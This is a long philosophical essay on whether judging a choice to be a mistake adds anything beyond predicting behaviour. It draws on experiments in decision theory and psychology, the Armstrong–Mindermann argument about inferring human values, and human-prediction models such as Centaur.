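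But the principle of charity does little to identify which choices are mistakes. An interpreter who applied it without limit would arrive at the greedy decomposition, in which people want whatever they do. The word "enough" implies a limit on how much rationality to assume, but the principle does not set that limit. And I can assume that a stranger reasons as I do, in order to understand him, without claiming that he should.

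David Papineau denies that norms are built into belief at all. In his half of the symposium *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney, 1999), he accepts that there are truths about how people ought to form beliefs. But he thinks they all derive from some moral or personal value that people place on having true beliefs, just as the advice to tune a car well derives from wanting it to go fast. He imagines an elderly man who avoids evidence about his chance of developing cancer because it would upset him. If every believer had some reason to seek the truth, this man would have one, even if other considerations outweighed it. Papineau doubts that he has any. He concedes that a determined opponent can insist that the man is breaking a special norm of belief, but he finds it hard to see why anybody should care about such a norm.

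Papineau also argues that infants and higher mammals seem to have beliefs without following any norms of reasoning, while adults often violate logic and elementary probability theory. Davidson's followers can account for the adults, since the principle of charity requires only that believers be rational enough. Infants and animals are harder for them to explain, and some philosophers have accepted the unattractive conclusion that animals have no beliefs.

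If Papineau is right, people can describe a mind without evaluating it, which seems to help the objector. But he also reports an argument by the philosopher John Broome that counts against the objection. Suppose the dieter wants to lose weight and has to decline the cake to do so. Broome shows that we can conclude only that she ought, if she wants to lose weight, to decline the cake. We can't drop the condition and conclude that she ought to decline it, even though she does want to lose weight. Similarly, a married man necessarily has a wife, but it doesn't follow that John, who is married, necessarily has a wife, since he could have stayed single. So a complete and correct description of what the dieter wants, and of how to get it, still does not amount to the verdict that she should have declined. Papineau accepts that even the "ought" inside the conditional needs explaining.

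### Drawing "ought" from "is"

Some psychologists think their field would be better off without such verdicts. Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, distinguish three uses of words like "ought" and "should". People use them to evaluate, as when they say that poverty should not exist; to direct, as when a passenger tells a driver which exit to take; and to state what they expect, as when someone says that Ron should be able to catch the 4:25 to Birmingham.

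The magistrate was not making a forecast when she condemned a fifth drunk-driving offence that she had fully expected. The redundancy claim is therefore wrong to treat all verdicts like the remark about Ron's train.

Elqayam and Evans's main example is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, G, 3 and 7. Participants have to turn over only the cards they need to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. By the standards of logic they should turn over the A and the 7, because only an A without a 3 would break the rule. About 10% of participants typically do.

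Psychologists disagree about whether the others are making a mistake. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that the common choices are a good way to get information about whether the letters and numbers are connected. In their earlier work, Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued for the logical standard, on the grounds that the most able participants tend to meet it. Both pairs know the same results and have no obvious reason to make different predictions about the next hundred participants, so they come about as close as real judges do to passing the same-prediction test.

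According to Elqayam and Evans, experiments can decide between two theories of what people do, but not between two standards for what they ought to do. Anyone who argues that a standard is correct because most people, or clever people, meet it is inferring an "ought" from an "is". Many philosophers since David Hume have regarded this as a fallacy, though others defend it in special cases. Adding a premise, such as that everyone ought to reason as clever people do, would make the argument valid, but someone would then have to justify the premise. Stanovich and West later gave up this way of choosing a standard.

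Elqayam and Evans want psychologists to follow the example of linguists, who describe how speakers of African American Vernacular English use double negatives without calling those double negatives bad grammar. They make an exception for applied work. Therapists who treat compulsive gamblers have to judge that the gambling is bad for their patients, and teaching these patients the correct theory of probability has proved effective.

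They criticise the use of verdicts in basic research, and their criticism presupposes the reply's account of what verdicts mean. If a verdict were only a prediction, an experiment could show whether it was right. Their treatment of goals is more helpful to the objector. They think that whether people achieve their own goals is a plain matter of fact, and many everyday verdicts seem to be about that. However, somebody has to identify the goals first, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this can't be done from behaviour alone.

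Oaksford replied that a psychologist reading a participant's answers is in the position of Davidson's interpreter, and can only look for the theory that makes the most rational sense of them. He also thinks that some norms are universal. Suppose a woman will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60p for another worth £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Her mistake was to give rain and no rain probabilities that add up to more than 1. More generally, anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can be offered bets that are bound to lose them money. So people ought to obey those laws if they want to avoid guaranteed losses, and since practically everyone does, Oaksford sees little point in stating the condition.

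Oaksford adds that fitting the data isn't enough to make a theory a norm. Some researchers report that quantum probability describes people's judgements better than ordinary probability theory does, but he knows of no argument that people who violate quantum probability are open to sure losses.

This is a reasonable defence of a minimal set of norms. Broome's argument about the dieter shows that a condition everyone meets is still a condition, even if it goes unstated. The rule against sure losses also settles few of the verdicts people argue about. For example, the customer can pay rude sellers £3 less all her life without holding inconsistent beliefs.

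### Whether everyday judgements depend on values

If people's norms affect their verdicts, experiments may be able to detect this in how people describe behaviour. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In one version, the vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

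Eighty-two percent of those who read about harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill without caring what happens to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he had done that intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the two experiments gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. The more blame or praise participants gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53).

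An objector can say that blame distorts people's judgement here, or that it distorts only their choice of words. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman took the second view. As Knobe notes in a reply to them, they accept that moral considerations affect how people use the word "intentionally" but question whether this reveals anything about the concept. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that do not, and finds problems with both.

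An objector who accepts the redundancy claim will find it hard to argue that blame distorts people's judgements. That argument implies that people should have left blame out, and under the redundancy claim, saying so adds nothing to the prediction that 82% of them will call the harm intentional. The objector could instead mean that blame makes people worse at predicting the chairman's behaviour. That would be a factual claim, but Knobe did not test it, because he did not ask anyone to predict anything.

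His experiments are still only indirect evidence for the reply. Participants judged whether an effect was intentional, not whether a choice was a mistake. The two stories also justify different predictions, because a chairman who goes ahead despite the harm has shown that he will do damage for money, while one who goes ahead with a helpful programme has shown nothing unusual.

Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, come closer to the test, because some of their participants rated the same move by two standards. The move was in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Asked what a rational person would do, 197 participants said defect and 190 said cooperate. Asked about a reasonable person, 84 said defect and 303 said cooperate.

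In a longer version, one player defected in the first round although the other had cooperated. Participants thought this player equally rational whether he then cooperated or defected again, but reasonable only if he cooperated. They were not simply using "reasonable" to mean "kind", because when a player had cooperated and the other had defected, they thought it both more rational and more reasonable for him to defect in the next round than to keep cooperating.

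The two standards also differ on generosity. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has no say. Across three experiments, participants expected a reasonable person to share between 7% and 20% more than a rational one. Grossmann and colleagues infer that people who depart from the predictions of game theory may be following another standard of good judgement rather than misunderstanding the game. If so, an economist who records a generous offer as an error is judging people by a standard they were not following.

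These results are open to the objection that "rational" and "reasonable" simply mean different things, so that calling a move rational but not reasonable is no more contradictory than calling a man tall but not heavy. The two standards disagree only if both are used to answer the same question. In a follow-up, *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (2025), Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues asked 465 people for five adjectives describing a person of sound judgement. Of the 429 different adjectives participants gave, "rational" was the fifth most common and "reasonable" the tenth. This is some evidence that the standards do address the same question, since people seem to regard both as forms of sound judgement. The two can therefore conflict over whether a particular move was sound.

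The words also affect behaviour a little. In one of the 2020 experiments, 1,116 people remembered a time when they had acted either reasonably or rationally, and then played the Dictator Game. Those who remembered acting reasonably offered $4.28 on average, and those who remembered acting rationally offered $3.96. We would expect this difference if people use these standards to guide their own choices as well as to label other people's.

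Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller as evidence that cultures judge behaviour differently. Miller asked Americans and Hindus in India to explain the actions of people they knew. According to a summary by the Goethe-Institut, 45% of the Americans' explanations of bad behaviour referred to the wrongdoer's personality and 15% to the context. Of the Indians' explanations, 15% referred to personality and 32% to context.

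This supports the reply less than it first appears to. If a driver leaves the scene of an accident, one person may mention that he is selfish and another that he was late for work. Both may be right, so an objector can fairly call this a difference of emphasis. We also cannot infer how harshly people judge an offence from how they explain it. *Not That Important Why You Did It* describes two studies in which Asian and Asian American participants relied less than European Americans on their explanation of an offence when deciding how much to blame the offender.

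Miller also found that American children aged 8 to 11 mentioned personality in only 13% of their explanations of bad behaviour, so Americans apparently acquire the habit as they grow up. This fits the objector's suggestion that people learn from those around them how to label behaviour. But people can learn standards the same way. Children learn table manners from their parents, and when they later say a guest shouldn't have started eating before the others, they are not predicting what the guest will do at the next dinner.

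## Whether a mistake can be redefined as a choice the person will regret or correct

Someone who says that a guest shouldn't have started eating before the others may be predicting that she will be embarrassed when she notices that nobody else has started, even if he isn't predicting how she will behave at the next dinner. This suggests the objector's best answer so far, which is that "mistake" could simply mean a choice that the person will regret, would take back if better informed, or would disown after thinking about it. Calling a choice a mistake would then be a prediction about the chooser, and making it would require no norm.

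The answer fits Armstrong and Mindermann's framework well. The dieter's policy includes anything she will say about the cake afterwards, so someone who knew the whole policy would learn nothing more from being told that the cake was a mistake.

### Regret, correction and reflection

The simplest definition is that a choice is a mistake if the person will later wish they had chosen differently. This works for a man who sends his boss an angry email at midnight and wishes the next morning that he hadn't. It fails for people who never learn that another choice would have been better. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, note that competing energy suppliers sometimes sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and that consumers often fail to pick the cheapest. A householder who overpays for years and never compares tariffs won't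 regret her choice, yet nearly everyone would say she made a mistake.

The objector can include the householder by defining a mistake as a choice the person would change on learning the facts, since she would switch if she saw both bills. But this definition also makes every losing bet a mistake, however sensible. For example, a man might pay £10 for a ticket with a nine in ten chance of winning £100. The ticket is worth £90 on average, so he is right to buy it. If it loses, the definition makes his purchase a mistake, because he would have kept his £10 had he known it would lose. The objector could fix this by counting only the facts the man could have known at the time, but then someone has to decide which facts those are.

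The objector may instead say that a choice is a mistake if the person would disown it after careful thought. The man who wrote the email would disown it, while the man with the losing ticket would probably stand by his purchase. Pressure from other people makes this definition hard to apply. Suppose a woman marries outside her family's religion, and her relatives argue with her for months until she agrees that she should never have done it. She has thought about little else, but few outsiders would conclude that the marriage was a mistake. It is hard to exclude judgements made under pressure, since her relatives would say that they only made her think. Reflection can also create the attitude it is supposed to reveal, as when people in choice blindness experiments argued for answers they had never given and moved towards them.

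### Savage's second thoughts

Decision theorists already use a version of the definition by reflection. According to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), the theorist Itzhak Gilboa calls a way of behaving rational for someone if they don't wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. The best-known person to have changed his mind in this way is Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms.

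In the version Savage later published, one choice is between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other is between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows what each gamble pays if a 100-ticket lottery decides the outcome.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

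Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 pays the same as Gamble 2. Savage's sure-thing principle is that outcomes which are the same either way should not affect a choice, so someone who takes Gamble 1 should also take Gamble 3. After comparing the gambles ticket by ticket, Savage switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

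Dietrich and colleagues ask what Savage's error was, since he had not misread the prizes or the probabilities, or lost his self-control. He had changed how he looked at the problem. The overall chances of 10% and 11% are nearly the same, which makes the larger prize in Gamble 4 attractive. But if the gambles are compared ticket by ticket, choosing Gamble 4 means giving up $500,000 on ticket 1. Savage approved of the ticket-by-ticket view, on which he had built his theory. Someone less attached to it could follow his argument and still return to Gamble 4 when she thought about overall chances again. The principle also doesn't settle which choice to change, because moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would have satisfied it too.

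In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. According to Dietrich and colleagues' summary, 59% of the 29 participants at first made the same pair of choices that Savage had made at lunch. These participants then read the case for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S. The others, who had obeyed the principle, read the case for breaking it by a fictional Dr A. When given a chance to reconsider, most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S.

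If a mistake is a choice the person would regret or correct on reflection, then most of these violations were not mistakes. The sample was too small to establish much, and the choices were hypothetical. But *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that violations also persisted in two recent and much larger experiments after people heard the argument against them.

Slovic and Tversky also asked 39 other people to rate the arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais's side, but their choices mostly followed Savage's principle. So an objector who defines a mistake as a choice the person would regret or correct on reflection has to decide whether to go by what people think of an argument or by what they choose after hearing it.

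### Breaking a rule one has endorsed

Dr S asked people to obey somebody else's rule, whereas the experiment in Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) confronted people with rules they had endorsed themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person would not maintain the violation after understanding the full implications of the rule and of their choices. This definition is close to what the objector needs.

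The 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. For each of six rules, they decided whether to let the rule choose between lotteries for them or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. Some participants might have agreed to anything the experimenters showed them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. One opposite was to prefer C to A after preferring A to B and B to C. Participants accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

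They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which were likely to tempt them to break the rules. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it: people who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time and people who had not accepted it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule and their choices on one screen, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

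| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you take A from A, B and C, take A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you take A over B and B over C, take A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: if two options share a part, replacing that part in both should not change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
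| Independence: if you take A over B, do so when both are mixed with the same C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the option with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The few conflicts missing from each row ended in some other change, such as new choices that still broke the rule.

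Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that 60% of the conflicts revealed a mistake, usually in the choice of lottery but sometimes in the decision to accept the rule. In the conflicts left unresolved, participants saw a rule and their choices that broke it side by side on the screen, and kept both. Nielsen and Rehbeck do not think it is obvious which to call the mistake in these cases.

Fatigue may be part of the explanation. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. That difference could be chance, but the figures were 33% and 65% in another version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves. If a mistake is whatever someone would correct, whether a choice is a mistake can depend on how many screens the person has already worked through.

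An online experiment with 500 people creates more difficulty for the objector. It tested only independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle. When people had accepted the rule and broken it, they changed their choices in 31% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24%. The figures were almost the same, at 31% and 22%, when people had accepted and broken the opposite rule. The objector has to say that people who changed their choices to fit the opposite rule were also correcting mistakes. That is consistent, but most people would say the mistake was accepting such a silly rule.

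In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online sample, revisions also varied with participants' scores on a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Among participants with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped independence. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped independence.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule, taking into account that many answers came from the same people. Participants corrected their choices reliably more often for a real rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For some of the other rules, the comparison was weak because hardly anyone had accepted the opposite. In their new online sample of 451 people, participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of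 the rule about irrelevant alternatives, compared with 7% for its opposite. The effect is real, but smaller and less general than the original totals suggest.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises another possibility, that people regard their violations as rational and keep them on purpose. Someone who doesn't understand why a choice breaks a rule and someone who understands but rejects the explanation will both leave the choice unchanged. If a mistake is defined as a choice the person corrects, neither has made one, although only the second person has made an informed decision to keep the choice.

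### Setting aside suspect choices

Welfare economists met this problem because they traditionally judge how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer. They infer those preferences from choices, so the method gives no clear answer when a person's choices conflict. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug asked a median price of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, even when the delivery time was the same. As with anchoring, the results don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, or whether an apple is a better choice than a Mars bar.

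In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed continuing to rely on people's choices, but excluding a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. One of their examples is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, although the traffic is coming from the right. His stepping out does not show that he wants to be hit by a car. Among the remaining choices, option x counts as better than option y only if the person never picks y when x is available. If those choices conflict, the method does not rank the two options.

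Infante and colleagues criticise a broader practice they call preference purification. Economists who follow it treat inconsistent decisions as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without those mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

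According to Infante and colleagues, this assumes that a rational agent is trapped inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell. Psychologists can describe the shell, which includes hunger and the effects of a question's wording, but nobody describes how the agent inside reasons or explains why it would put a single value on a mug. The workers already knew what apples and Mars bars were like and that they got hungry in the afternoon, so more information and closer attention might well leave the conflict unresolved. Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to speak of mistakes about the energy tariffs, but only because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever anyone's state of mind.

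Defenders of these methods can answer that the methods don't need an inner agent. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't require anyone to have consistent preferences, because it can leave the value of the mug unsettled. A claim about what someone would choose with full information is about the same person in different circumstances. Similarly, we can say that a man wouldn't have sent an email if he had been sober without assuming that he had a separate, sober self while drunk.

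These are good replies to the charge about an inner agent, but they answer the objector less well. A method that leaves conflicts unsettled can't resolve many of the cases people argue about. Except in cases of plain misunderstanding, like the visitor's, deciding which choices are suspect also takes more than prediction. An experiment can show that the workers choose differently when they are hungry than when they have just had lunch, but it doesn't show which condition makes their choices worse.

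### Regret as a normative assumption

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong treats "stated regret is accurate" as a normative assumption. He thinks feelings of regret are one of the main reasons people believe they have particular wants, usually the opposite of what they regret. He also separates regret about an outcome from regret about an action. Someone who asks "Why didn't I stop to think?" is blaming the way she chose, which helps her to see herself as partly irrational. With this distinction, we can say the man with the losing ticket regrets only the outcome.

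Regret cannot identify mistakes without an assumption, because what a person says is also part of their policy. Under the greedy decomposition, the dieter wanted to eat the cake, and afterwards she wanted to say that she shouldn't have.

People are sometimes insincere or confused about their regrets. To filter out the unreliable ones, Armstrong considers training a system on examples of lies and half-truths that people have labelled. But the labels are also statements by people, who have biases of their own. The woman's relatives, for instance, would label her regret about her marriage as sincere, and her friends might not. Armstrong concludes that collecting what people say about their values, and what they say about those statements, would not be useless as a way to define human values, but he expects it to fail badly in some unusual cases.

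### Whose reaction counts

Each repair to the objector's definition added a condition. The full definition is that a choice is a mistake if person p would reject it at time t, after learning information i, in circumstances k. Specifying all four gives a labelling rule, but the person's policy doesn't determine which rule to use, as with Martin's crisps. Someone could correctly predict that the dieter will regret the cake that evening, have no feelings about it by the summer, and wish at eighty that she had eaten more cake.

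This seems to reintroduce the norm, because a judge who relies on what people think when they are calm, sober and well informed presumably believes that this reaction is the one that should count.

The objector has a good answer, which is that the choice could be a convention. The sea rises and falls, so surveyors had to agree on a level from which to measure the height of mountains. Another level would have changed every height on the map, but nobody thinks the surveyors were expressing their values. English speakers may similarly have agreed to use "mistake" for a choice that the chooser would disown the next morning, judging by what she could have known at the time. If so, someone who calls a choice a mistake is just predicting that the chooser would disown it on those terms.

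This position is consistent, and facts about how people use the word may never refute it. But people can usually replace a convention without losing anything they care about. If every surveyor measured from a metre higher, the mountains would be no harder to climb. If everyone agreed to include regret produced by pressure, the woman's marriage would count as a "mistake", but her friends, while accepting the new usage, would still think she had been right to marry. They would need another word to say so, and they would keep arguing with her relatives using that word. This is what one would expect if Gibbard is right that such judgements express norms.

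The same thing happens with Ruth and Colin. Suppose they both know that the customer will never regret offering the rude seller less, whatever she learns and however long she thinks about it. Under the convention, Ruth is wrong to call the low offer a mistake. But she can stop using the word and still believe that the customer should have the chocolates at £8, and Colin can still disagree.

The objector may accept that, since the redundancy claim is about what verdicts contain, not how to treat people. But then the convention gives nobody a reason to act on a verdict. A friend deciding whether to move the cake out of the dieter's sight still has to choose whether to go by what the dieter wants at the party, what she will say that evening or what she will think at eighty.

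## Value learning if the judgements add nothing to prediction

If the objector is right, someone who says that the dieter slipped is only predicting, in different words, what she will do and say. The argument from agreement then fails, because the agreement has a simpler explanation. People expect much the same behaviour from the dieter and have learned the same words for it. Their shared vocabulary would still select one decomposition in the formal sense, but it would not be evidence of what she wants.

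Armstrong's hope of extracting the right assumptions from people would fail too, because it relies on people having some skill at separating wants from errors. Without that skill, they have nothing for an AI to copy. An AI that studied a million of their verdicts would learn when English speakers use the word "slip", but it still wouldn't know whether to put cake in front of the dieter.

### What a perfect predictor still lacks

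Even if human judgements add nothing to prediction, a machine that predicted behaviour perfectly would have no grounds for choosing a reward function, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. An objector therefore could not conclude that value learning is easy on the grounds that such a machine would know everything there was to know.

The gap also appears when the machine tries to use Bayes' rule. To infer a reward function R from a policy π, it needs to know how likely that policy would be if R were correct:

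P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term is the probability of each planner p before the machine has seen any behaviour. It represents how common impatience is, for example, or how common it is for people to do the opposite of what they want. Behaviour can't supply these probabilities. Human verdicts might have helped, but if the objection is right that they add nothing to prediction, they can't, and the problem remains.

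A cautious designer might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever people want. The result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues limits how well any such policy can do, since under some reward function its regret is at least half the largest possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Reversed signs explain where the half comes from. Changing the sign of every reward also changes the sign of every policy's value, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). If we add a policy's regret under R to its regret under −R, these two terms cancel:

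Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = V\*(R) + V\*(−R)

The right side is the gap between the best and worst values any policy can achieve under R, so it is the same whichever policy we choose. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half the gap or more.

Suppose an assistant orders either cake or fruit for each of ten office parties. Either each cake party is worth 1 and each fruit party −1, or the reverse. If the assistant always orders cake, it scores 10 in the first case and −10 in the second, which is 20 short of the best possible score. If it orders cake for five parties and fruit for the rest, it scores 0 and falls 10 short in both cases. This halves the worst-case shortfall, and no other split makes it smaller.

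The bound limits what a designer can guarantee. An assistant that always orders cake may happen to be right, and a designer who thinks people probably want cake can expect much lower regret, but that probability is itself an assumption about what people want. The bound matters more for more powerful systems because it is a fraction of the worst they could do. That fraction is a series of bad parties for a caterer, but could be many deaths for a system that runs a hospital. The bound also applies to a system that does nothing, since doing nothing is a policy.

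The objector can answer that there is no regret to worry about if there is no fact about what the dieter wants. This answer is consistent, but the assistant still has to decide what to order.

### How well machines predict people without naming wants or errors

Nobody has a perfect predictor, but researchers have built models that predict many human choices well without a separate reward function or planner. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *Centaur* (2024) and later described in *Nature* in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of text transcripts from 160 psychology experiments with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript describes what a participant saw and did, and Centaur learned to predict the participant's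 responses.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower scores are better. An average of 0.44 means the model typically gave that choice a probability of about 64%. The scores in the table are comparable only within a row, because some tasks are harder to predict than others.

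| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | No comparison |

Centaur predicted new participants better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Some of those models represent something like wants, by giving each option a value and assuming that people tend to choose the option with the highest value. So a machine can predict choices better than some models of wanting without a separate component for wants. This is weak evidence for the order claim, because that claim is about how humans predict, and because Centaur may use what Llama learned from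 a great deal of human writing about wants and mistakes.

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts choices for the right reasons. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks it predicted best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. On two of the tasks, it did so even when it was given only the person's earlier choices. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, though it predicted best when given the full text.

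Later work suggests that such shortcuts explain only part of the success of models like Centaur. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data and tested eight of them on altered transcripts from 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. But when Oh and Gobet cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did slightly worse than guessing. On average, then, the models' success depended on information about what the participants had seen.

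Oh and Gobet also found that models with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it on new participants. But only three of their 14 models predicted choices in 18 unfamiliar experiments better than the best language model without the extra training. Centaur did better than Llama on new tasks in a larger collection, Psych-201, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Other models cover more than laboratory tasks. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares Centaur with Socrates, which was trained on social-science surveys, and OSim-8B, which was trained on conversations, social simulation and role-play.

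Some critics mainly object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) accepts its predictive success but denies that it is a general theory of thought. A designer who agrees with the objector can accept both criticisms, since the objector thinks prediction without a theory of the mind is all there is to have.

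In a case study by Binz and colleagues, participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Using the Centaur model, the researchers found a short, understandable formula that predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did. It combines two shortcuts, counting the good ratings and favouring the most reliable expert. The formula describes how people weighed the experts' ratings, but even a better fit would not show whether they weighed them well.

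### Imitating people

A designer who can't separate wants from errors could build an AI that does whatever the person would have done, but it would repeat their errors. If an owner would stay on an expensive electricity tariff for years, an assistant that imitates her will keep her on it. A strict objector can call this a mistake only as a way of predicting that she will be annoyed when she sees the bills, but that doesn't make her any less annoyed. Imitation also wastes any ability that the AI has and the person lacks. The assistant might be able to compare 200 tariffs in a second, but it won't, because its owner never compares any.

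A model that predicts people well may still be bad at imitating them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a game in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. People usually notice and switch. A model that always predicts that players will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, because it is given each real choice before predicting the next one. But if the model plays the game itself, it may never switch.

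Namazova and colleagues found a similar problem with Centaur. It was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simulated learner, but when it played for itself it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs not at all. On another gambling task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on that task, so it is unsettled how well Centaur imitates people. Still, a designer who wants an imitator has to test both how it acts and how well it predicts.

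### Treating every choice as wanted

The designer could instead assume that people want whatever they choose, which applies the greedy decomposition. Social media companies do something close to this when they rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

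*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared that ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

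| Users' answers | Engagement feed compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

Users liked the engagement feed slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less. Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site when tweets were ranked by engagement than when the most recent came first.

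The objector can accept this result, even though users seem to have been drawn into reading things they didn't want, because their survey answers are behaviour too. Someone who could predict both what a user would linger on and what she would tell a researcher would learn nothing more about her behaviour from hearing that she didn't want the angry tweets. The experiment shows that these two kinds of behaviour diverge. Treating the survey answers as the better guide to what she wants requires a normative assumption.

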